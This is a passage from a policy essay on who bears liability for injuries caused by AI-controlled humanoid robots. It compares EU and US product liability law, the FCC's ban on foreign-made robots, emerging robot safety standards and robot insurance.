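| Draft published but not passed | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia | Late November |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden | Late summer |
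| First steps only | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia | Late summer |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | Late summer |

People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it, although courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. If Austria is late, a worker injured by a robot in Vienna could have weaker rights than one injured by the same type of robot in Bratislava. Bulgaria's draft would limit the effect of a delay by applying retroactively to products marketed from 9 December.

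The national laws may also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for a victim to claim that proof is too difficult. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to revive it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

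The new product directive already does much of what van Sparrentak wants for robots on sale. But she also wants the law to cover testing and development, and a manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A visitor injured by a prototype would probably have to rely on national law and prove that the company was careless. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how several incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during tests have drawn attention to this gap.

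### American law on parts suppliers

American law is more lenient toward suppliers. Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound part is generally not liable just because somebody else built it into a dangerous product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Giving technical advice or building a part to the customer's specification usually doesn't count as substantial participation.

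This can leave victims with nobody to pay them. In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont and nearly always lost. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996, reasoning that Teflon was a sound material with many uses and that Vitek had designed the implant. A robot integrator with few assets is in much the same position as Vitek was.

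A more recent case gives victims some hope of holding a model maker liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google over the death of her teenage son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed several product liability claims to go ahead, including one that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped integrate its AI models into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has ruled on that argument. If courts accept it, NVIDIA would be more likely to be held liable for the reference robot, whose parts it chose, than for a robot whose maker simply downloaded GR00T.

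No American court seems to have settled who is liable when a humanoid's parts come from several companies. In an article on humanoids that Mondaq republished, Ian Stewart expects the first serious home-robot case to resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot. He predicts that there will be long fights over proprietary data and that manufacturers will blame the owner for misusing the machine or failing to supervise it.

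A separate line of cases deals with parts added after the sale. Several companies sold pumps, turbines and other equipment to the US Navy as bare metal, and the Navy later added asbestos insulation. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn the sailors. The makers relied on the "bare metal" defence, under which a company has no duty to warn about a part it did not supply.

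In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that defence by six votes to three. It also refused to make companies warn about every addition they could foresee. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product requires a part if, for example, the manufacturer tells buyers to add it or the product would be useless without it.

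The *DeVries* ruling covers only maritime law and only the duty to warn, so a state court hearing a case about a warehouse accident would not have to follow it. California's Supreme Court largely accepted the bare metal defence in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). In 2016, New York's highest court took a position closer to *DeVries*.

### A robot body sold without a model

Unitree's business is a good test of these rules. Katja Forbes, who writes about machines as customers, describes her May visit to its showroom in *We Do the Body. The Customer Does the Brain* (2026). The title paraphrases what Unitree's marketing vice president told her. Forbes also quotes the company's share offering filing, in which Unitree told investors that it "does not fully understand the specific usage scenarios of customers".

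That is one translated sentence, quoted second-hand from a document meant to warn investors about risks. It could still help Unitree in an American court, because a company that doesn't know what a robot will do can hardly have taken a substantial part in designing the finished system. Under *DeVries*, Unitree could also argue that its robot body does not require an outside AI model, since a person can steer it by remote control.

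Unitree sells robots with software tools for developers and a slot wired for NVIDIA's Jetson computer, according to Forbes. A company that prepares its robot for an AI model would find it hard to deny that it expected one. Unitree would find this even harder to deny for the H2 Plus, which it sells as part of NVIDIA's reference design.

In Europe the statement would help Unitree much less. The test there is what use a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, whether or not it asked its customers, and a humanoid lifting crates near people is easy to foresee. Unitree would still not be responsible for a customer's AI model merely because it provided a slot for one or recommended a brand. The European Union's recitals expressly reject those grounds for responsibility. But the robot body Unitree made might be defective if people were entitled to expect it to resist a dangerous command. The table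 gives the likely results, which could change with the facts and the state.

| What goes wrong | Under the EU directive | Under the law of most US states |
|---|---|---|
| A defective joint in the body breaks | Unitree is liable | Unitree is liable |
| The customer's model swings the arm at a worker and the body obeys | The model maker is liable if the model was defective; Unitree is too if the body should have limited the force | Unitree probably isn't liable for a sound body; the claim against the model maker is unsettled |
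| Unitree helps to design the combination, which proves unsafe | Unitree may be liable with the integrator | Unitree may be liable for its part in the integration |
| Unitree's later update makes the arm dangerously fast | Unitree is liable | Unsettled, partly because courts disagree on whether software is a product |

### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress would settle whether AI is a product by classing AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue AI developers in federal court, for example over a defective design or an inadequate warning. A deployer that substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable. The bill would mainly affect companies such as NVIDIA, and it would do little about a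 mechanical body that contains no AI.

Before offering an AI system in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. A victim could then sue a Chinese developer without delivering the papers in China, which can take many months, but collecting damages would be as hard as before.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when Durbin also leaves the Senate.

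### What robot model licences disclaim

Model makers use their licences to disclaim most of this liability. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, published the code for its openpi robot models under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Under it, users accept the software "as is" and take on the risks of using it. Unless the law requires otherwise, they can't recover damages from the people who wrote it. Anyone who uses a model under NVIDIA's standard Open Model License must also protect NVIDIA against third-party claims over that use.

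The model maker's licence generally doesn't affect an injured worker's claim, because the worker never agreed to it, and the European Union's directive rules out any such limit. The integrator did agree to it, so if it compensates the worker and asks the model maker for a share, it may find that it has promised to cover the model maker's losses instead. Courts in some countries, including Germany, may refuse to enforce such terms if they are unfair, even between businesses. The AI LEAD Act would also restrict them.

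### Can a general supplier foresee every use?

Suppliers object that they can't guard against uses they know nothing about. Forbes describes a team in Delhi that bought a Unitree G1 humanoid, installed Google's Gemma 4 language model and a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs, and took the robot out among people in the street. She thinks Unitree probably doesn't know this modified robot exists. It would be strange to make Google pay if the robot knocked somebody over, since Gemma is a general model that Google did not design to control a walking machine.

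Liability can also drive suppliers away. DuPont won nearly all the jaw implant cases, but defending them was expensive, and it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers also pulled back, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect most of them from such lawsuits. A model maker might likewise stop publishing its models or license them only to large customers, which would hurt small integrators most. In January, Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, raised a related concern about the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

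The objection is much weaker for a model such as GR00T. NVIDIA built GR00T to move robots, so the company knows that people will often be within reach, even if it can't predict whether a robot will fold laundry or stack crates. Strict liability also wouldn't make a supplier pay for every accident, because there must still be a defect and the supplier can blame a bad design by the integrator. A supplier can also state which uses it has tested and charge more for riskier ones, though in Europe a warning alone does not excuse a product that is otherwise defective.

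On balance, the case for supplier liability is good when the supplier makes a part specifically for robots, and poor when someone has adapted a general product without the supplier's knowledge. Courts can distinguish these cases fairly well by asking whether the use was foreseeable. But they can do little about a supplier that has no assets within their reach and whose home government won't enforce the judgment.

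## The view that robots from rival countries should be kept out

A government can keep a foreign supplier's robots out of the country even if no court can reach the supplier. The United States did this on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of national security risks. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list can't get it.

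The FCC had little choice, because the law obliges it to list equipment once national security agencies find an unacceptable risk. According to the FCC (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House warned that hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans, or take control of the robots remotely. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports that the agencies also worried about supply. A handful of countries make most of the world's actuators, grippers, batteries and sensors, and the agencies said some of those countries had shown a willingness to disrupt American supply chains during political tensions.

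Damages do little to prevent this kind of harm. Suppose a Chinese company has 5,000 robots in American warehouses. The prospect of compensating workers for broken wrists gives it a reason to test its gearboxes. But if Beijing ordered it to switch off every robot during a crisis, the company would be unlikely to refuse just because a Texas court might award damages. The warehouses would also struggle to recover their business losses under product liability law, which mostly covers injuries and damaged property. And if a foreign intelligence service has already copied a warehouse's floor plan, damages can't make it secret again.

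In *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots?*, Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the ban. He argues that requiring companies to store robot data in the United States would not be enough, because the manufacturer could still disable a robot, withhold its updates or use it in an attack. He compares importing advanced foreign humanoids to putting foreign soldiers in American homes and factories. That comparison is exaggerated while most American buyers of these machines are, by his own account, researchers.

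Alden's argument about timing is better. Replacing a few thousand robots now would cost far less than replacing millions later. The United States learned this with telephone networks. Congress has provided about $5 billion to help small carriers remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies to new models of what the FCC calls "advanced robotic devices". These are machines that move along the ground, can work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. They also have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls functions such as movement or perception. The definition covers humanoids and robot dogs, as well as warehouse carts, delivery robots and most robot vacuum cleaners.

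Drones have their own entry on the FCC's Covered List. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that the robot entry excludes connected cars, surgical robots, powered wheelchairs and fixed industrial arms. The ban therefore doesn't cover a Chinese arm bolted to a factory floor, but it probably covers the same arm on a wheeled base.

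An American company that builds its humanoid in Mexico needs an exemption, just as a German company that builds one in Munich does. The exemption is called a Conditional Approval. Only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can grant it for robots. Applicants must disclose every owner with at least 5% of the company, the nationality of its directors, the origin of every component and the party responsible for software updates. They must also submit a timed plan for moving production to the United States and report on it every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

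In practice the exemptions will probably favour American allies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that a company that relies heavily on Chinese parts is very unlikely to win approval, even if it promises to build factories in America. For other products on the list, most approvals have gone to companies from the United States or allied countries. By early December there was no public sign of an approval for any robot or a lawsuit against the ban. Business groups have objected, however, according to Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes*.

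Shops may keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners may keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The ban doesn't affect federal government purchases either, though separate procurement rules may.

This is a large exception for Unitree. The company told investors that its main products, including the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids, already had authorisation, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The H2 Plus, the body of NVIDIA's reference robot, is not among the models Ma names. If it needed its own authorisation and didn't have one by 28 July, nobody can sell it commercially in the United States without a Conditional Approval.

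American laboratories might still get unauthorised robots. Alden points out that a company or research institution can import up to 4,000 units of each model for genuine testing or product development. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40, which would still be plenty for most universities.

### Counting the American parts

A robot needs no exemption from the ban if it counts as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the federal government normally uses for its own purchases. The maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029.

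Take a robot with $20,000 of components:

| Delivery date | American components must exceed | Foreign components must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2028 | $13,000 | $7,000 |
| From 2029 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Few humanoids are likely to pass the test. On McKinsey's estimate, the actuators alone would cost $8,000 to $12,000 here. Even at the lower figure, a robot with imported actuators would fail, no matter how many of its other parts were American. The onboard computer can also count against it, because the test is based on where a company makes a component, not where it designs it. An American company's computer board built in Taiwan would normally count as foreign.

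However, the test covers only the components that go directly into the finished robot. An actuator built in Ohio would normally count as American at its full cost even if its magnets came from China. A robot could therefore pass the test and still depend on Chinese magnets, the kind of dependence the agencies warned about.

Lawyers disagree about whether the FCC's ban has a loophole. When the government buys commercial off-the-shelf goods, it generally waives the 65% requirement and asks only that they be made in the United States. Morrison Foerster and Morgan Lewis read this waiver as part of the FCC's test. If they are right, a company might assemble a popular humanoid in Texas from mostly Chinese parts and sell it freely. Alden replies that the waiver applies only to government purchases, while the FCC's ban concerns imports and sales. The two readings differ enough that the FCC will probably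 have to settle the question.

Software hardly affects whether a robot goes on the Covered List. The definition of an advanced robotic device mentions AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, whether they run on the robot or on a distant server, but the weights only help decide whether a machine fits that definition. Whether it is foreign depends entirely on the hardware, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The origin of the software comes up only if the company applies for a Conditional Approval.

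So the ban covers an American model on a new Chinese body, but not a Chinese model on a qualifying American body. An engineer in Shanghai could train and update the software that moves an American-made humanoid around a power station, and the robot would need no exemption. That is hard to reconcile with the fear of remote control. Other measures may fill the gap, since ABC News reported in July that the US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese open-source AI models.

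Selling a body without an AI model doesn't avoid the ban either. Unitree's robots come with firmware that controls how they move, and firmware counts as software under the definition.

### How the rule for connected cars differs

The US Commerce Department took a different approach to cars. Its connected vehicle rule, completed in January 2025, restricts software and hardware linked to China or Russia, with separate restrictions for each. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and cover the programs that connect a car to outside networks or drive it automatically. The hardware restrictions start with model year 2030 and cover the parts that provide the connection, such as cellular modems.

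| Product | Robot ban | Connected vehicle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Germany, with no Chinese or Russian link | Needs a Conditional Approval | Allowed |
| Made in America, driven by Chinese software | Allowed if enough parts are American | Barred from model year 2027 |
| Made in America by a Chinese-owned company | Allowed if enough parts are American | Barred without special permission |
| Made in America, with a Chinese motor but no other link | Depends on the total cost of foreign parts | Allowed |

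The car rule matches the stated danger better than the robot ban does. Chinese control software might let Beijing spy on people, but a German robot vacuum gives it no obvious way to do so. The car rule also gave manufacturers years to find new suppliers, while the robot ban took effect the day the FCC announced it.

Tracing the origin of software is harder than adding up the cost of parts. A model may start from published Chinese weights, receive further training in California and contain code from volunteers in ten countries. The car rule partly allows for this by exempting certain older software and most open-source software. But older software loses its exemption if a company under Chinese or Russian control continues to maintain it. A carmaker that keeps old Chinese code may therefore lose access to the engineers who know how to repair it.

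The two policies also come from different parts of the government. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's recent bans raise doubts about the future of the Commerce Department office that handles such technology.

### Suspicion on both sides

The agencies cited several security flaws in foreign robots. In early 2026, one flaw gave outsiders access to live cameras, microphones and floor plans from thousands of household robots, according to The Decoder. In spring 2025, researchers reported what appeared to be a built-in backdoor in a Unitree robot dog, which let outsiders reach its cameras and controls. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* says researchers later found the affected software running on the networks of several universities, including MIT and Princeton.

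The other flaw affected several Unitree models, including humanoids. It could let an attacker take over one robot and then spread to others nearby. These are serious failures for a company whose machines work around people. But neither report shows that the Chinese government planted or used the flaw it describes, and carelessness could explain both. Unitree says its robots' data stays in the United States.

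Unitree is also on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, a claim that Beijing "firmly opposes", according to ABC News. The listing mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts, so it doesn't stop a university or warehouse from buying a G1.

China has similar suspicions about American suppliers. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said that American experts had described ways to track such chips and shut them down remotely. Members of Congress had been calling for location checks in exported chips, which made the concern more plausible. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

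A European integrator could make both complaints. If its robot combines GR00T with a Unitree body, Washington might cut off access to the model and Beijing might cut off the supply of spare parts. Keeping out every supplier that answers to a foreign power would leave the integrator with very few parts.

China's Ministry of Commerce has called the FCC's ban discriminatory and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it stays, Ma reports. The dispute arose before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for September. The ban was still in force in late October.

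### Does a robot's origin predict whether it is safe?

A company's country of origin is a reasonable guide to which government can give it orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required manufacturers to report newly discovered security flaws to the government within two days. Even a well-run Chinese company would have to comply. For a robot that patrols a power station or an airbase, this is a good reason to buy elsewhere, whatever the company's safety record.

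But a robot's origin is much weaker evidence of whether it will hurt someone by accident. The agencies cite only flaws in foreign products and don't compare them with American ones. Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoids, so even if every maker were equally careless, researchers would find most of the flaws in Chinese machines. A fair test would compare flaws per model, or injuries per thousand hours of work, between Chinese and American robots doing the same job. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for humanoids.

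The exemption process won't supply that evidence either. Applicants must say where the firmware comes from and who updates it, and Morrison Foerster expects the Department of War to consider whether each product poses a security risk. The Verge was therefore slightly too harsh when it noted, according to The Decoder, that the process covers where companies design and build a robot but includes no security questions. But the information that Morgan Lewis lists doesn't include how hard an arm can strike a person, how quickly the robot stops or how often its model fails to detect a hand. An American-made humanoid could do badly on all of these and remain outside the ban.

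The ban also has a commercial purpose, which helps explain why it covers allied countries and counts American parts. Manufacturing Dive quotes Robert Little, a robotics adviser, who at first thought the ban was about cybersecurity but now sees domestic production as its "ultimate purpose". Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, which competes with Unitree in robot dogs, praised the ban in endorsements published by the FCC, calling it support for the American robotics industry. Alden wants the ban to create an "American Unitree".

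More domestic production could make it easier to hold someone responsible for an injury. An American court can seize the assets of a factory in Ohio and order its engineers to testify. The factory would help less if it were a small subsidiary that assembled foreign designs and owned little besides its tools.

### Robots already in use

The ban does nothing for someone a G1 injures next year. It doesn't stop more G1s from arriving, and it doesn't require Unitree to repair the robots it has already sold, explain an accident or pay for one.

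Adding robots to the FCC's Covered List nearly made the existing ones more dangerous. Under rules that took effect in December 2025, companies can no longer make certain changes, including software updates, to authorised equipment once its type is on the list, so robot makers couldn't have sent out even a security patch. The FCC had run into the same problem with drones. It listed them on 22 December and didn't permit updates until 21 January. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* explains that blocking updates from an untrusted supplier can leave devices already in use less secure over time.

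The FCC permitted updates for robots on the same day as the ban. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. These include security patches and changes that keep a robot working. It is less clear whether the waiver covers updates that give an old robot new abilities, such as lifting heavier loads.

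The waiver is sensible, but it lets Unitree, the supplier that the agencies distrust, keep sending new software to robots in American buildings. If the company wanted to misuse the robots, an update would be an obvious way to do it. A stricter policy could require an independent American laboratory to inspect each update first, though this would delay urgent fixes.

The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a G1's elbow joint tended to overheat and jam, Unitree could send an update that slows the arm. But it might need special permission from the FCC to fit a redesigned joint, even if that were the proper repair.

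The FCC does sometimes give permission. On 22 October it granted Intel a one-year waiver for some foreign-made robots, to avoid disrupting the chipmaker's manufacturing for its customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). This appears to be the waiver that the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an older robot. A university that wants safer elbows for three G1s may find it harder to persuade the FCC than Intel did, because chip supplies are nationally important.

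The FCC has not yet adopted permanent rules for older equipment, and they could be stricter. In July it proposed ending imports and sales of some drones it had already authorised, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Unitree has warned investors that the same could happen to its robots. Ending sales would limit the number of people at risk, but machines already in warehouses and laboratories would remain.

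Unitree would then have less reason to look after them. The United States provided 13.3% of its revenue in the latest period it reported to investors, down from 19.5% the period before. A company that hopes to sell its next humanoid to American customers has a reason to patch the old one, answer investigators' questions and settle claims, but much of that reason disappears if it has no prospect of selling there again. Good behavior is also unlikely to win back access, because a company that builds its robots in China will probably fail the exemption process however safe they are.

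Buyers can partly protect themselves through their contracts. Morrison Foerster advises them to make suppliers promise compensation if the ban forces buyers to remove or replace a robot. The same contract could require the supplier to provide safety updates for ten years and release its records after an accident. An insured American distributor might be able to honour such a promise, but if the promise comes only from a company in Hangzhou, the buyer may have to enforce it in China.

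## The view that shared standards, certification and insurance should do the work

Supporters of the fourth view want governments to agree on common tests, independent laboratories to certify the robots that pass, and the law to require insurance for every robot at work. A company in Hangzhou may ignore a judgment from a Texas court, but it can't easily avoid a test its robot has to pass before anyone in Texas may buy it. Robots from Ohio, Munich and Hangzhou would all be tested for how hard their arms strike a person, which is not a criterion in the American ban. An injured worker would claim from a nearby insurer, without having to sue anyone abroad.

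Compulsory insurance could also give a small integrator a reason to run a worthwhile test it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, a €50,000 test would have removed a 1% chance of €10 million of harm, but the integrator had only €2 million to lose. If the law made the integrator insure the full €10 million, a fair premium would be about €100,000 without the test and close to nothing with it. The test would then save the integrator money, provided the insurer could tell whether the integrator had run it.

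### Certificates, and duties that follow control

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require safety evaluations and a certificate before robots go into public use. Each robot would have a model card, a document describing its training, safety benchmark results, intended settings and safety measures. Regulators could then confine the robot to those settings. The requirements would vary with the risk, so a child's toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine.

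They leave open who would do the testing, which could fall to a new national laboratory or private companies. They think it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which check things like materials and locking mechanisms, to judge an AI-controlled robot. They also want lawmakers to name the party responsible for an autonomous robot, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars. They do not propose an insurance scheme.

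Testing a robot that can meet too many situations to check one by one relies partly on statistics. If a robot completes 30,000 varied tasks without a dangerous movement, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate in similar conditions is below one in 10,000 tasks. Ten robots, each doing one task a minute, would finish that test in 50 hours. To show a rate below one in ten million, they would need almost six years. For rare accidents the tester therefore has to rely on simulation, which may not match the real warehouse.

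Liu, who works at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, addresses a wider problem in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026). Liu defines governance lag as the delay and mismatch between a measurable change in the use of AI-driven robots and an institutional response that can deal with the consequences. Governments may be slow to see where robots are working, to act on what they see, and to help the people who lose out. Liu focuses mainly on jobs and market power, and admits that direct data on robots with general AI models are still thin.

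Liu's answer to the second delay applies directly to robots whose model, body and integrator come from different countries. Under the principle that "responsibility must follow control", model makers, platform companies, integrators and deployers would each have duties matching the decisions they control, including a duty to report incidents. Records would link each robot's model version, components and settings to what happened at the site. Because the supply chains cross borders, Liu would base the disclosure duties mainly on where robots are sold and used, regardless of where the supplier is based.

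Liu does not want "undifferentiated joint liability" for every company involved. That position is sensible for a regulator deciding who must report what, but as a rule for compensation it could again leave the worker with the broken wrist to work out which company controlled what.

### What the robot standards test

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers installing it for a job, along with tools, fences and other machines. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without power. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safer, but it can make a humanoid fall over. A 70-kilogram humanoid may then land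 on the person who pressed the emergency stop.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, with further rounds of comments and voting to come. According to ISO, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, and also robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. Most importantly for a robot whose AI model, body and integrator come from different countries, it doesn't cover the safety of integration, which ISO has left to a Part 2 that it will develop separately. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version of Part 1.

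China is moving faster. In February it released a standard system for humanoid robots, a plan for the standards the industry needs. More than 120 research institutions, companies and other bodies worked on it. Its six parts include computing, limbs, complete machines, safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that a draft guideline in August called for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

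China's first six national standards, which are recommended rather than mandatory, came out in the autumn and take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general specifications, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, manipulation and simulation tests, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). The AI model largely handles perception and planning, so these standards address it more directly than the ISO standards do.

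Mandatory standards are further off. On 2 December China's industry ministry proposed nine and gave the public until 9 December to comment, according to its *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The proposal would only start work on the standards. One would cover electrical safety and another mechanical safety. A third, on ethics, would include rules for tracing responsibility and give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter, Xinhua reported. The code would identify the robot after an accident, but investigators would still need to know which version of the AI model it was running.

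| Standard | AI model | Body | Combination | Who may certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | No separate test | Part 1 | Part 2, but not the risks of moving around | The maker can usually declare compliance or hire a laboratory |
| Draft ISO 25785-1 | No separate test in its published scope | Yes, for balancing robots in industry | Left to Part 2 | Nobody until ISO publishes it |
| China's six recommended standards | Perception and planning | Motion control and manipulation | General specifications for humanoids | Voluntary, so buyers decide what proof they want |
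| China's nine proposed mandatory standards | Algorithms, under the ethics standard | Electrical and mechanical safety | Not settled | Not settled |

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify products, so a certificate that mentions ISO 10218 comes from a laboratory or certification company. A buyer has to read the certificate to learn whether anyone tested the robot with its current AI model. European machinery law requires an outside examiner for certain high-risk machines but lets manufacturers assess most others themselves.

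### How rivals wrote the rules for driverless cars

Rival countries already write car rules together at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) in Geneva. On 24 June the forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. China, the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan developed them jointly, and China led the drafting of the core content, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The American delegate told a January session that the United States was proud of the work, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

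UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes rules that require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and to show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the car drives at least as safely as a competent person. The manufacturer must also record safety data and keep monitoring its cars after the sale. The rules include few requirements for how the car is built.

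WP.29 put the same requirements into two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without another check. The United States, China and Canada have not joined that agreement. They voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require members to accept each other's approvals, CTV News reported. Each can keep its own method of approval. American carmakers normally certify their own vehicles, while China requires government approval and plans to add more detailed requirements.

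The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, and they have six months to object. At least 13 of the 62 members, more than a fifth, would have to object to stop it. Under the 1998 agreement, countries still have to write the rules into their own law.

WP.29 is good evidence that rivals can agree on how to test a dangerous machine, but much weaker evidence that they will allow each other's machines into their markets. The United States helped write the UN rules, yet its connected vehicle rule bars Chinese driving software starting with model year 2027, regardless of how well it performs in the tests.

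Robots also lack some advantages that cars had. WP.29 began its automated driving programme in 2015, with treaties and approval authorities already in place. Its rules put the duties on the vehicle manufacturer, and a robot may have no obvious equivalent. Delivery robots might need a vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), but a humanoid in a warehouse is not really a vehicle. ISO's robotics committee is a more natural place to start, though its standards are binding only when a law or contract requires them. Export controls could also limit what American and Chinese engineers may tell each other on that committee.

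### What insurers will cover

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but humanoids have produced very few. Standard car, property and liability policies usually don't cover the risks of robots, so insurers are developing new ones and pricing robots by the day, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Daily pricing makes some sense, because a humanoid that works all week can hurt more people than one in storage.

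In October the insurer Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux announced what they describe as Britain's first household policy for humanoid robots (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*). It covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). At least one insurer will therefore take on the risk, but the policy isn't evidence that safer humanoids get lower premiums, which would give makers a reason to improve.

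Other insurers are moving away from AI risks. Since January, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses apply to systems that create content or responses. It is unclear whether that includes a model that outputs robot arm movements, and a business could easily find out only after an accident.

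A business may also have several policies and not know which one applies. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Hinton (2026) quotes Yoav Levy, who runs the monitoring company Upstream. Levy points out that hacking, faulty software and bad configuration can all cause the same damage, and that each may involve a different responsible party and policy. He sells the monitoring that would identify the cause, but he is right that somebody has to identify it. A compulsory scheme could make one insurer pay the victim first and leave the insurers to argue over liability afterwards.

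Premiums may be a poor guide to safety even when insurers have more data. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warned that lower injury rates may not reduce liability losses from robotaxis in American courts. If a few exceptionally large jury awards, known as "nuclear verdicts", dominate an insurer's costs, a maker that halves the injuries its vehicles cause may see little change in its premium.

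Shared AI models also make robots harder to insure. Insurance works best when accidents happen independently, but a bad update to one model could make 2,000 robots dangerous at once. An insurer that covered them all would probably cap its total payout, and a government might have to cover losses above the cap.

### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault fund would go further. The injured person would have to show only that a robot caused the injury, not that the robot was defective or that anyone was careless. The fund would pay medical costs and lost wages under fixed rules, and could then try to recover the money from a company whose product was at fault. The fund's lawyers would deal with the courts in China or California, so the injured person wouldn't have to.

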